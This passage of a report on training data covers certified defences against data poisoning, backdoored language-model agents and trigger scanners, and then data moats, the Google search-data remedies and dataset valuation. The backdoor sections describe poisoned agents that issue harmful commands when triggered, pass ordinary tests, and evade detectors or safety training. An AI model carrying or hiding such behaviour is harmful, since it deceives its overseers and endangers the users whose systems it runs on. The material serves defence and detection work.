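Suppose a developer trains 1,000 spam filters in this way, and 700 of them classify a message as spam while 300 do not. A fixed rule assigns each training example to a part, using only the content of that example. Adding a poisoned example therefore changes one part and at most one vote. In the worst case, it moves a vote from the winning side to the other, which narrows the gap by two. After 199 poisoned examples the vote is still at least 501 to 499, but one more could produce a tie. If ties go to the losing side, the guaranteed number is

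(winning votes − losing votes − 1) / 2, rounded down

Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part. The same vote therefore protects against only 99 altered examples.

The guarantee is stated as a number of examples, so it is the same whether the developer has 100,000 messages or 100 million. It holds for any kind of poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this includes backdoors, provided the attacker has to poison the training data to make the trigger work. The developer also doesn't need to know whether the data is already poisoned. If the vote is 700 to 300, removing any 199 examples would leave the result unchanged, so 199 or fewer planted examples cannot have decided it.

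The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from little data. Levine and Feizi tested it on handwritten digits, small photographs of objects and animals, and German traffic signs. The last column shows how many examples could be added or removed with the method still guaranteeing correct answers for half the test images.

| Images | Training examples | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed number |
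|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the training data into many parts gives a strong guarantee against poisoning for digits, because a model can learn them from 50 examples. With photographs, using more parts weakened the individual models so much that the guarantee got worse.

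The results are far better if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn general visual features from all the images and use only its own part of the labels. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on the photographs and withstood 392 changed labels. This could suit a firm that trusts its own images but buys its labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, based on an unproved conjecture, that this method and the one it improves on are within a constant factor of the best achievable guarantee if the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. Large further gains may therefore be impossible.

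The method is impractical for large language models. Splitting the 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens of the largest K2-Horizon model into 1,000 parts would leave 15.1 billion in each. That would raise the perplexity of a 7-billion-parameter model from about 7 to about 12, by Hoffmann and colleagues' constants. Every answer would require running all 1,000 models and having them vote on each token. Where several continuations are reasonable, the vote would be too close to guarantee much.

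Even when all 1,000 models agree, partition voting tolerates only 499 poisoned examples, and an attacker who posts comments automatically could plant thousands. The method is better suited to small classifiers, possibly including those that filter a corpus.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Standard tests don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass them all. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on such tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned agents got the first token of a command right 67.2% of the time and the clean agent 64.6%, so a developer choosing by these scores would have picked the poisoned models.

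Testing a model on more ordinary prompts does very little to reveal a backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples. If one real request in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 100,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including it.

A better behavioural test uses the names, file paths, dates and languages that the agent will encounter in use, on an isolated computer where a harmful command can do no damage. Testers may not need the exact trigger. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the harmful command appeared at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of prompts with file paths that were absent from the poisoned data, and for 92.2% of prompts with paths that were in it. Testers should run each prompt many times, because a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts has only a 28% chance of showing up in 32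 runs. About 300 runs raise that chance to 95%. The test will still miss triggers that nobody would think to try, such as a random string.

### Searching for hidden triggers

Detection programs try to find such triggers without guessing. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and collect what it writes under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples from memory.
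2. Find strings that recur in this output.
3. Put each string before ordinary questions and measure three signs of a trigger. The model largely ignores the question, its output becomes less random, and the output departs from its normal answers.
4. Check whether any of the ten most suspicious strings sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. A partial match to the trigger was often enough to reveal a backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

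Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response and should be only one of several defences, according to the company's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). It also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the approach on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of such memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

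Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because those prompts don't activate it. The two models should then differ most on prompts close to the trigger. For four backdoors triggered by the topic or tone of a request, triggering prompts scored 7 to 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored at most 4. The method only ranks prompts by how suspicious they are, so a person still has to read the top of the list and judge what the prompts have in common. It also requires the public model to be clean.

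False-alarm rates vary widely among other detectors from 2026. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for unusual changes in a fine-tuned model's parameters. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks small add-ons for image generators by trying every token in the vocabulary.

| Detector | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed responses | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models |
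| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | All those tested | 2 of 6 clean models before a correction, 0 of 6 after it |
| *TokenScanner* | 96.6% | 11.0% |

The two false alarms in the second row came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. A detector calibrated on models trained one way can therefore wrongly flag a clean model trained another way as backdoored, and a buyer may not know how a downloaded model was trained.

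When backdoors are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most warnings wrong. If 100 of 10,000 add-ons on a website have backdoors, a detector with TokenScanner's rates would flag about 97 of them and about 1,080 clean ones, so only about one warning in twelve would be correct. Checks on individual requests have the same problem. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write by filling in hidden tokens, reports false alarms on 5.2% to 7.6% of prompts to clean models. At those rates, a service with a million requests a day would get more than 50,000 false warnings daily.

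Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues report that they already knew the planted behaviour and tried to recover its trigger, such as a particular year. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

It may be easier to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to detect an imminent harmful response with an AUC above 0.99, some without information about the trigger. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the classifiers may do worse on one that an attacker has designed to avoid them.

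Attackers can also edit a trained model's parameters directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor, and that advanced AI agents can spot the edits. This doesn't show that agents could spot a backdoor learned from poisoned data, which may be spread over many more parameters.

### Removing a learned behaviour

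A developer can easily delete a bad source from a dataset, then search the dataset to confirm that it is gone. A trained model has no separate record of what it learned from that source. Further training on clean text does little to undo a planted response, because such text rarely contains the trigger. Weight decay would weaken the response, but slowly. If each training step shrinks the relevant parameters by 0.003%, they still have 74% of their original size after 10,000 steps.

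Clean training has had mixed results. It nearly erased the fine-tuned backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but not the pretrained ones in Hu and colleagues' agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. Training the model against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the behaviour is gone or has only stopped appearing in tests.

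Knowing the trigger does not necessarily show how to remove a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language when a trigger appeared. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while turning off other features could suppress it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a method that works without knowledge of the trigger. The method disturbs a model's internal activity during training, which made backdoor removal more effective in the models tested. The paper concludes that no such result is a general guarantee.

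Retraining without the poisoned source is the only sure remedy when the trigger is unknown and a failure would be serious. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can start again from the base model, usually at little cost. Removing poison from the pretraining data is much more expensive. If 250 poisoned documents are placed at random in the training text, the first will appear, on average, only 0.4% of the way through the run, so going back to a checkpoint from before that point saves almost nothing. Retraining also removes only the sources that the developer has identified, which is another reason to record where data came from.

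A developer who cannot afford to retrain can limit the damage. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments with as few permissions as possible and requiring approval for risky commands. These measures work whatever the trigger is, because the agent has to issue a command before the command can do harm. But they slow the agent down and offer little protection against biased advice or subtly insecure code.

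### What official guidance covers

The main government guidance on training data is *AI Data Security*, a joint information sheet that the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) announced in May 2025. The NSA's partners included the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, 2025).

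According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the agencies advise developers to check the origin of all outside datasets, authenticate their sources and use digital signatures, which show who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. They also advise developers to screen data for malicious or inaccurate material and require suppliers to verify its integrity. They warn about expired domains and timed edits. CPO Magazine reports that the agencies also suggest obtaining models only from providers that can formally certify the integrity of their data.

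The evidence best supports the advice on signatures and origin, because checking them directly addresses the risk of swapped files. But a valid signature on a Wikipedia copy shows only that Wikipedia issued the file, which may still contain a bad edit. Screening is harder than the advice suggests, since current filters miss poisoned text that reads fluently. A provider can certify how it handled the data, but no available test can certify that a large model has no backdoor.

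NIST, the US standards institute, has made less progress on detailed controls. It published its final classification of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025 and is now turning it into specific security requirements. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) covers training, deployment and maintenance. As of October 2026, the web page for the project, now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only that outline and a concept paper, so developers who need detailed rules for a training set have to write their own. A separate NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, extends checks on suppliers to the origin and integrity of their data, according to the National Law Review.

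## Judging whether data gives a firm a lasting advantage

A dataset protects a firm only if rivals can't build an equally good product without it. Investors call lasting protection a moat, and many firms claim that their data gives them one. Most data advantages shrink as everyone's data grows, though Google's lead in search has lasted for years, partly because contracts kept its rivals short of users.

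### The data feedback loop

The usual argument that data gives a firm a lasting advantage rests on a feedback loop. Customers supply data by using a product, the firm uses that data to improve the product, and the better product attracts more customers. Hagiu and Wright (2020) write in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that many executives and investors expect this loop to eventually push competitors aside, and that this expectation is usually wrong.

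Web search is the best-documented case, because the US government sued Google for monopolising it and won. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) sets out the trial court's findings, though it presents only one side's account. A search engine records what people type, which results they click and whether they come back to try another. It uses these records to choose which pages to index, interpret misspelled queries and rank results. Better results attract more users, which increases advertising revenue.

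Google then spent part of that revenue to get more users. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers to be their default search engine. That was almost four times all its other search costs combined. About half of US queries came through the defaults these contracts covered, so the feedback loop in search depended on money and contracts as well as data.

For data to protect a firm without such help, four conditions have to hold, and the firm can test each of them.

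| Condition | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|
| More data still improves the product | A model trained on all the data clearly beats one trained on half of it |
| Rivals cannot get a substitute | A model built from public, purchased or generated data stays well behind |
| The data does not go stale | Dropping the oldest records makes the product worse |
| Users notice the improvement | People who try both versions choose the better one and stay with it |

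If only the third condition fails, the firm's archive is worth little, but the firm may still have an advantage from the fresh data its current users supply.

### Why the same ratio gives a smaller gap

The basic scaling law shows how the first condition weakens. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the data term is 0.311 for a rival with 140 billion tokens and 0.163 for a leader with ten times as much text. The last two columns give the perplexity of a 7-billion-parameter model.

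| Rival's tokens | Leader's tokens | Gap in loss | Rival's perplexity | Leader's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.15 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 0.08 | 7.7 | 7.1 |

In the second row, both firms have collected ten times as much data as in the first, so the data terms are 0.163 and 0.086. The leader still has ten times as much data as the rival, but the gap between their data terms is about half what it was.

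The rival also gains more from each new batch of data. Starting from the first row's figures, another 140 billion tokens would lower the rival's loss by 0.055 and the leader's by only 0.004. If the leader keeps collecting and the rival stops, the gap widens again, but it can never exceed the rival's data term of 0.311.

### When a small gap still decides a market

A small difference in quality can give one firm most of a market if people need only one product and can easily pick the best. Suppose there are two firms, and the leader's market share divided by the rival's is e^(k × gap), where gap is the difference in quality and k measures how strongly users respond to it. With a gap of 0.08, the leader gets 60% of the market if k is 5 and 98% if k is 50.

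The same formula shows when the feedback loop is strong enough to increase the leader's share. Suppose two firms' users generate 2.8 trillion tokens a year in total, each firm gets data in proportion to its market share, and the data is useless after a year. If the market starts split 60 to 40, the leader's loss is 0.019 lower. With k = 5, the leader's share falls to 52% the next year and the market moves back towards an even split. With k = 50, its share rises to 72% and keeps rising.

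Starting from a nearly even split, the leader pulls away if

k × b × data term > 1

where b is the exponent of the scaling law, 0.28, and the data term is each firm's when they have equal data. That term is 0.163 here, so the market tips towards one firm when k is above about 22. If the market generates ten times as much data, the data term falls to 0.086 and k has to be above about 42. More data for everyone therefore weakens the loop unless users also become more demanding. The values of k are invented, and the calculation leaves out prices and investment.

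In *Competing with Big Data*, Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) modelled two firms that repeatedly decide how much to spend on innovation. Data about users makes it cheaper for a firm to improve its product. They proved that such a market tips towards monopoly under mild conditions. The firm with fewer users would have to spend more for the same improvement, so it invests less. The leader then has little reason to innovate either, because it faces little pressure. They also showed that a dominant firm can sometimes use its data to take over a connected market, and that tipping can be avoided if the firms share their user data.

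This strong result applies to markets where usage data is the main way to improve the product and a rival can get that data only from its own users. Many products don't fit that description.

### Why investors doubt data moats

In *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, Casado and Lauten (2019) argue from their experience as investors in business software that most data advantages erode. They distinguish the effect of more data from a network effect. A new telephone subscriber directly benefits existing subscribers, who can now call one more person, whereas a new customer's data helps other customers only if it improves the product.

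Once a firm has collected the easy data, examples that add something new become harder to find and label, and they apply to fewer customers. In a factory, by contrast, the cost of each unit tends to fall with size.

Their main example is a chatbot for customer support. A startup that studied customers' questions found that a first batch of transcripts covered simple ones, such as where a package was, but that most of the rest were so messy or unusual that they appeared only once. Coverage levelled off at about 40% of what customers wanted, after which more transcripts gave no advantage.

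That ceiling was probably due to the limits of 2019 chatbots as well as the data. A current language model can understand an oddly worded question about a package without having seen that wording in a support transcript. On balance, this supports Casado and Lauten's conclusion, because a rival can now buy the skill that once came from a large collection of transcripts. The rival still needs access to the delivery records, which belong to the company buying the chatbot.

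Casado and Lauten also describe a startup with a handful of engineers that trained its system on synthetic data and beat two large incumbents. The incumbents had collected data around the world for decades, but it did not suit the task. The article does not name the companies or systematically count how many moats lasted or failed.

They do accept that data can protect a firm when few sources exist or when the data's owners will deal with only one supplier. Credit bureaus such as Equifax and Experian have dominated their markets for decades. Even public data can give some protection if cleaning it takes rare expertise. In some fields, a small improvement matters a lot. A cancer test that is 85% accurate will get far more use than one that is 80% accurate, and the extra use supplies more data.

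Hagiu and Wright compare smart thermostats with driver-assistance systems. A thermostat learns a household's habits within days, so a new competitor soon catches up. A driver-assistance system keeps encountering unusual road situations, and the consequences of handling one badly are serious, so additional data stays valuable for much longer.

The formal model in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023) separates two ways of learning from customers. A firm can pool data from many customers to improve the product for everyone, including people who have not bought it yet. It can also learn about one customer from that customer's own use, as a music service does with a listener's taste. Pooled learning helps the firm win new customers, while individual learning mostly helps it keep existing ones, because they would have to start again with a rival. An AI assistant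 that remembers a user's past projects can therefore be hard to leave even if a competitor has trained on just as much data.

### Evidence from retail and search

In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues used Amazon's own records to test what made its weekly forecasts of product sales more accurate. The forecast for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, though by less and less. Having more products in the same category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions. Forecasts also improved over time for reasons unrelated to the amount of data, which the researchers attribute to better models and technology.

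Amazon's size alone therefore did little to improve its forecasts. A rival that had sold the same product for as long might have predicted its sales about as well. Bajari was Amazon's chief economist at the time, and the company had an interest in the findings. The study also measured only the accuracy of forecasts, not whether better ones won customers.

Search engines differ mainly on rare queries. The trial court found that Google trained one of its ranking signals on 13 months of user data, which Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect, about 16 times as long.

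| Query | Searches at the larger engine | Typical error | Searches at the smaller engine | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 160,000 | 0.1 points | 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| Rare | 160 | 4 points | 10 | 16 points |

Both engines have enough data to rank results well for the popular query, but the smaller engine has so little data on the rare one that it can hardly distinguish a good result from a bad one.

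Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues found this pattern in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* They compared Google with a small search engine, Cliqz, and found that the overall difference in quality came from less popular search terms. In an experiment, they kept Cliqz's algorithm fixed and changed only the amount of data it could use. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's non-personalised ones.

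Old search data seems to matter much less than recent data. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) studied search engines that changed how long they kept their records because of pressure from regulators. They found little evidence that shorter storage made results less accurate. A rival would therefore need a share of current queries more than a copy of the archive.

The court record in the US antitrust case against Google contains some evidence that more data improves a search engine. Microsoft's Bing is the default in the Edge browser on Windows computers, and the trial court found that the added searches had helped bring Bing's quality on Edge nearly level with Google's. According to the US Department of Justice, a Google document quotes the company's chief scientist: "We don't have better algorithms than anyone else. We just have more data."

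Better results don't necessarily win users. In a field experiment for the 2025 paper *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and 33% wanted to keep using it afterwards. Simply making people choose between the engines raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. The researchers concluded that many users had underrated Bing or paid little attention to their choice, and that giving Microsoft Google's data might have only a limited effect on market shares. Neeva, a search startup founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries itself, but it closed within four years. The trial court blamed the closure partly on Neeva's lack of access to the best ways of reaching users.

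### How an advantage leaks from language models

Language model developers start with less exclusive data than a search engine has, because much of their pretraining text is public. Anyone can download Common Crawl, and open projects such as Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon have published how they filtered, mixed and rewrote their text. A developer who finds a better filter can keep it secret, but a competitor may find it independently or hire someone who knows it.

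A rival can also gain part of what a developer paid to teach its model by collecting the model's answers and training on them, a method called distillation. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this with its own models. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by a much larger model. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model of the same size and family that was trained with extensive reinforcement learning instead solved only 47%.

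Small datasets can be enough to teach some skills, as Kopiczko and colleagues showed by fine-tuning on 400 worked solutions. But copying a model's answers doesn't transfer all of its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the resulting models nearly as good as ChatGPT, but the models had learned its style better than its knowledge, and they improved little or not at all on tasks that the copied answers barely covered. Later open models are far stronger and can probably make better use of copied answers, but a rival still has to ask about a subject to get examples of it.

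Private usage data leaks much less. The provider of a coding agent can see which changes programmers accept, which ones they undo and where the agent gets stuck, while a rival that collects the agent's output sees only the changes. The provider also learns which tasks people bring, which is hard to guess from outside. This data does go stale, because a record of a mistake that newer models no longer make is of little use for training.

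Expert feedback is private too, but a rival with enough money can replace it. If one developer pays doctors to grade medical answers, a rival can hire other doctors. The rival can also train on the first developer's improved answers and get part of the benefit without seeing the grades. Usage data is harder to replace, because a firm needs users before it can collect any. Developers of closed models rarely publish how much either kind of data improves their products, so outsiders cannot tell how large an advantage the data gives.

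The gap between closed models and open ones, whose parameters anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long an overall lead lasts. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (December 2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open model was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the research group Epoch AI (October 2026), put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

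*AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (Abbott, 2026) argues that this gap would have widened or at least held steady if incumbents' data decisively protected them. Developers can also make up for missing data with licensed or synthetic text, search tools and specialised models. Abbott, a former general counsel of the US Federal Trade Commission, concludes that data can be valuable without being essential.

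Closed models' three-month lead over open ones looks like poor protection, and it reflects advantages in computing power and talent as well as data. But open models may be keeping up partly by training on closed models' answers. If so, the leaders' data matters a great deal, but rivals benefit from it too. A rival that depends on those answers will tend to stay behind. Three months is also a larger lead when models are improving quickly. And benchmark scores are a poor measure of products that depend on private usage data, where a lasting advantage is most likely.

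### The US order to share Google's search data

Google's search data is the main case in which authorities have ordered a firm to share a data advantage. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and he issued the final judgment on remedies in December 2025 (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*).

The judgment requires Google to give approved rivals a one-time copy of certain data from its search index, which should help them start building their own. Google must also share data about queries and clicks, but not its advertising data or its algorithms. For five years, it must also supply rivals with finished search results and text advertisements. A rival can use those results for at most 40% of its queries in the first year and less in each later year, so it has to develop its own engine. AI companies qualify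 if they plan to invest and compete in search. Google can charge rivals for the data, the search results and the advertisements.

The court banned Google's exclusive contracts and limited its default deals to one year, but refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. He refused in May, partly because he expected the transfers to take some time, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026). A technical committee recommends which rivals to approve and how often Google must update the user data, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) explains. In August, a status report from the US Department of Justice (2026) showed that the parties were still discussing legal protection for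 the committee's members and staff. Google has objected that some of the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond the judgment, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

The government has appealed too, because it wants the ban on default payments that the judge rejected. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026. The sharing order remains in force until the court rules, but the court could change or overturn it.

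### The European version

The European Union imposed a similar requirement through regulation. Since March 2024, its Digital Markets Act has obliged Google to offer anonymised search data to rival search engines. Rivals made little use of the first dataset Google offered. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google had removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots that offer search. The Commission therefore adopted detailed rules in July 2026.

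| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One copy of certain index data, plus query and click data | A continuing supply of query, click, view and ranking data, at least seven days old |
| Who qualifies | Rivals that meet security and privacy standards and plan to compete in search | Search services with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU that have operated there for two years, or newer firms with more than €50 million of investment |
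| Main limits | A falling cap on the use of Google's finished results | No training of general-purpose AI models, no systematic copying of Google's results, and five years of access at most |
| Next step | A decision on the appeals | Google's final price offer, due by January 2027 |

The European price will mainly cover Google's cost of preparing and delivering the data plus a reasonable return, regardless of the data's value to a rival. Google was due to finish the dataset in November 2026. The proceedings that produced these rules cannot lead to fines (European Commission, 2026), so punishing Google for breaking them would require a separate investigation.

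The privacy rules limit what rivals can learn. Google must remove names, addresses and exact times, separate each user's queries from one another, and suppress queries that are very long or contain rare terms. Each user must also be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Rivals must pass an audit before they receive any data and another every year.

These protections affect rare queries most, where Google's advantage is greatest. The loss should be much smaller than under Google's own method, because many rare queries contain only common words in unusual combinations. A question about a squeaking brake on a folding bicycle could stay in the data, while one containing a person's full name would usually be removed. The data's usefulness will depend largely on how many rare queries made up of common words remain.

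### Arguments over forced sharing

The case for sharing data is strongest when a firm gained it unlawfully. The US court found that Google's contracts had deprived rivals of queries for more than ten years, so banning the contracts alone would have let Google keep the benefit. Google also keeps its data after sharing it. With diminishing returns, a given batch of data should improve a small engine far more than it improved Google's.

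MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports Google's argument that sharing data would cause irreparable harm by exposing its proprietary information, and would endanger the privacy of hundreds of millions of Americans. The privacy risk is real, since people type secrets into search boxes and nobody can take back leaked data. The audits and the removal of rare terms reduce this risk but make the data less useful.

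In its appeal, Google also objects that the court never measured how much better rivals would have done without the contracts. The US Department of Justice replies that nobody can reconstruct how the market would have developed over ten years without them, and that the firm that broke the law must bear this uncertainty. That is a reasonable legal answer, but it leaves open how much of Google's lead came from the contracts and how much from a better product.

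Abbott objects more generally that firms will spend less on collecting, cleaning and labelling data if they expect to have to share it, and that courts are badly placed to decide which data is essential and what it should cost. The argument about incentives applies fully to a carefully labelled medical dataset. It applies less to search queries, which Google receives whenever people use its product and would collect anyway. The US order partly reflects this distinction, since it does not require Google to hand over data that is largely a product of its own engineering.

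Sharing may also fail because people might not switch. The judge acknowledged that device makers will tend to stay with Google as long as it can pay them the most, and said he might reconsider a ban on payments if competition does not recover. Sharma argues that the remedies can succeed even if Google remains the largest search engine. Market share alone is therefore a poor measure of success. Repeating the comparison of rare queries after a rival has used the data for a year would be more informative, because it would show whether the rival's results have improved and whether Google has improved its own in response.

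## Working out what a dataset is worth

A dataset's value to a developer depends partly on what the developer could use instead. A simple account is

net value = value of the improvement over the next-best data − costs of acquisition, cleaning and storage − expected losses from legal claims, poisoning and retraining

An expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. In this invented example, a firm building an assistant to review contracts can license 1 million or 2 million annotated contracts. Its next-best option is a free public collection. Dollar amounts are in millions.

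| | 1 million contracts | 2 million contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the improvement over the free collection | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Licence | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Cleaning and storage | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Expected legal claims | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Expected poisoning and retraining | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Net value | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Doubling the dataset improves the model but cuts the net value from $1.4 million to $0.3 million. Because returns diminish, the second million contracts add only $0.5 million of value. Cleaning, storage and expected losses for those contracts come to $0.6 million, so the firm should refuse them even if they were free.

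The dataset's value also depends on what alternatives are available. If someone published a better free collection that gave $2 million of the same improvement, the first million contracts would add only $1 million, for a net value of −$0.6 million. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, describe public datasets such as Common Crawl as substitutes that hold down commercial prices.

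The first row is the hardest to fill in, because researchers measure improvement in loss or accuracy and a firm needs it in money. One way to convert it is to give the better model to some customers and compare their renewal rate with that of the other customers.

### Measuring what a dataset contributes

The most direct way to measure a dataset's value is to train one model with it and another without it, then compare their scores. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, call this leave-one-out and argue that it divides credit unfairly. Suppose datasets A and B are identical, and adding either one or both raises a model's score by 10 points. If the model is trained on both, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so leave-one-out gives each a value of zero, although removing both would lower the score by 10 points.

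The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a dataset's contribution over every order in which the datasets could be added.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

The shares add up to the full 10 points. Datasets that always contribute equally get equal shares, and one that never changes the score gets nothing.

The Shapley value can be used to divide a payment among contributors, but it can mislead a buyer. A developer who already owns A should pay nothing for B, which is identical, although B's Shapley value is 5. Sellers can also exploit the rule. If B's owner supplies a second copy under another name, each of the three identical datasets has a value of 3.3, and that owner's total rises from 5 to 6.7.

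Shapley values can be negative, which helps developers find harmful data sources. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient records from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre's value was clearly negative. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly.

The main obstacle is the number of training runs, because ten datasets can form 1,023 combinations and each needs its own model. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) instead samples 64 random orders of the datasets and reuses the result whenever a combination recurs. With ten datasets, that takes at most 431 runs. This is feasible for a few large sources and small models, but not for valuing millions of documents separately.

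### How well cheaper estimates work

Attribution methods try to estimate each document's effect without retraining the model. Most compare how a training document and a test question would each change the model's parameters. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) checked four methods against 400 retrainings of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on different parts of a fine-tuning set. It scored each method by correlation, where 1 would mean that the method ranked the results perfectly.

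| Method | What it uses | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few saved versions of the model | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | One version of the model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | One version, with compressed data | 0.18 |

The accurate method also works on a larger model. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model with a random 1% of the examples removed. Their predictions of the resulting losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. However, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as a training run for each test question, and it becomes less accurate as more data is removed. It is therefore a poor way to price a dataset that makes up a fifth of the corpus.

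Redundant data also makes it harder to trace what a model learned to particular documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. When each fact appeared in only one document, a method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, while a plain keyword search still did well. Changing how the methods score individual tokens helped greatly, but real text seldom contains such distinctive keywords or such clear answers. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that no attribution method was best on every task and that simpler classifiers sometimes did as well or better.

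Even accurate document scores would not give a price for a whole dataset. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the scores of separate documents do not add up to the effect of the group. Text that once helped a model may also add little after the model has learned from it.

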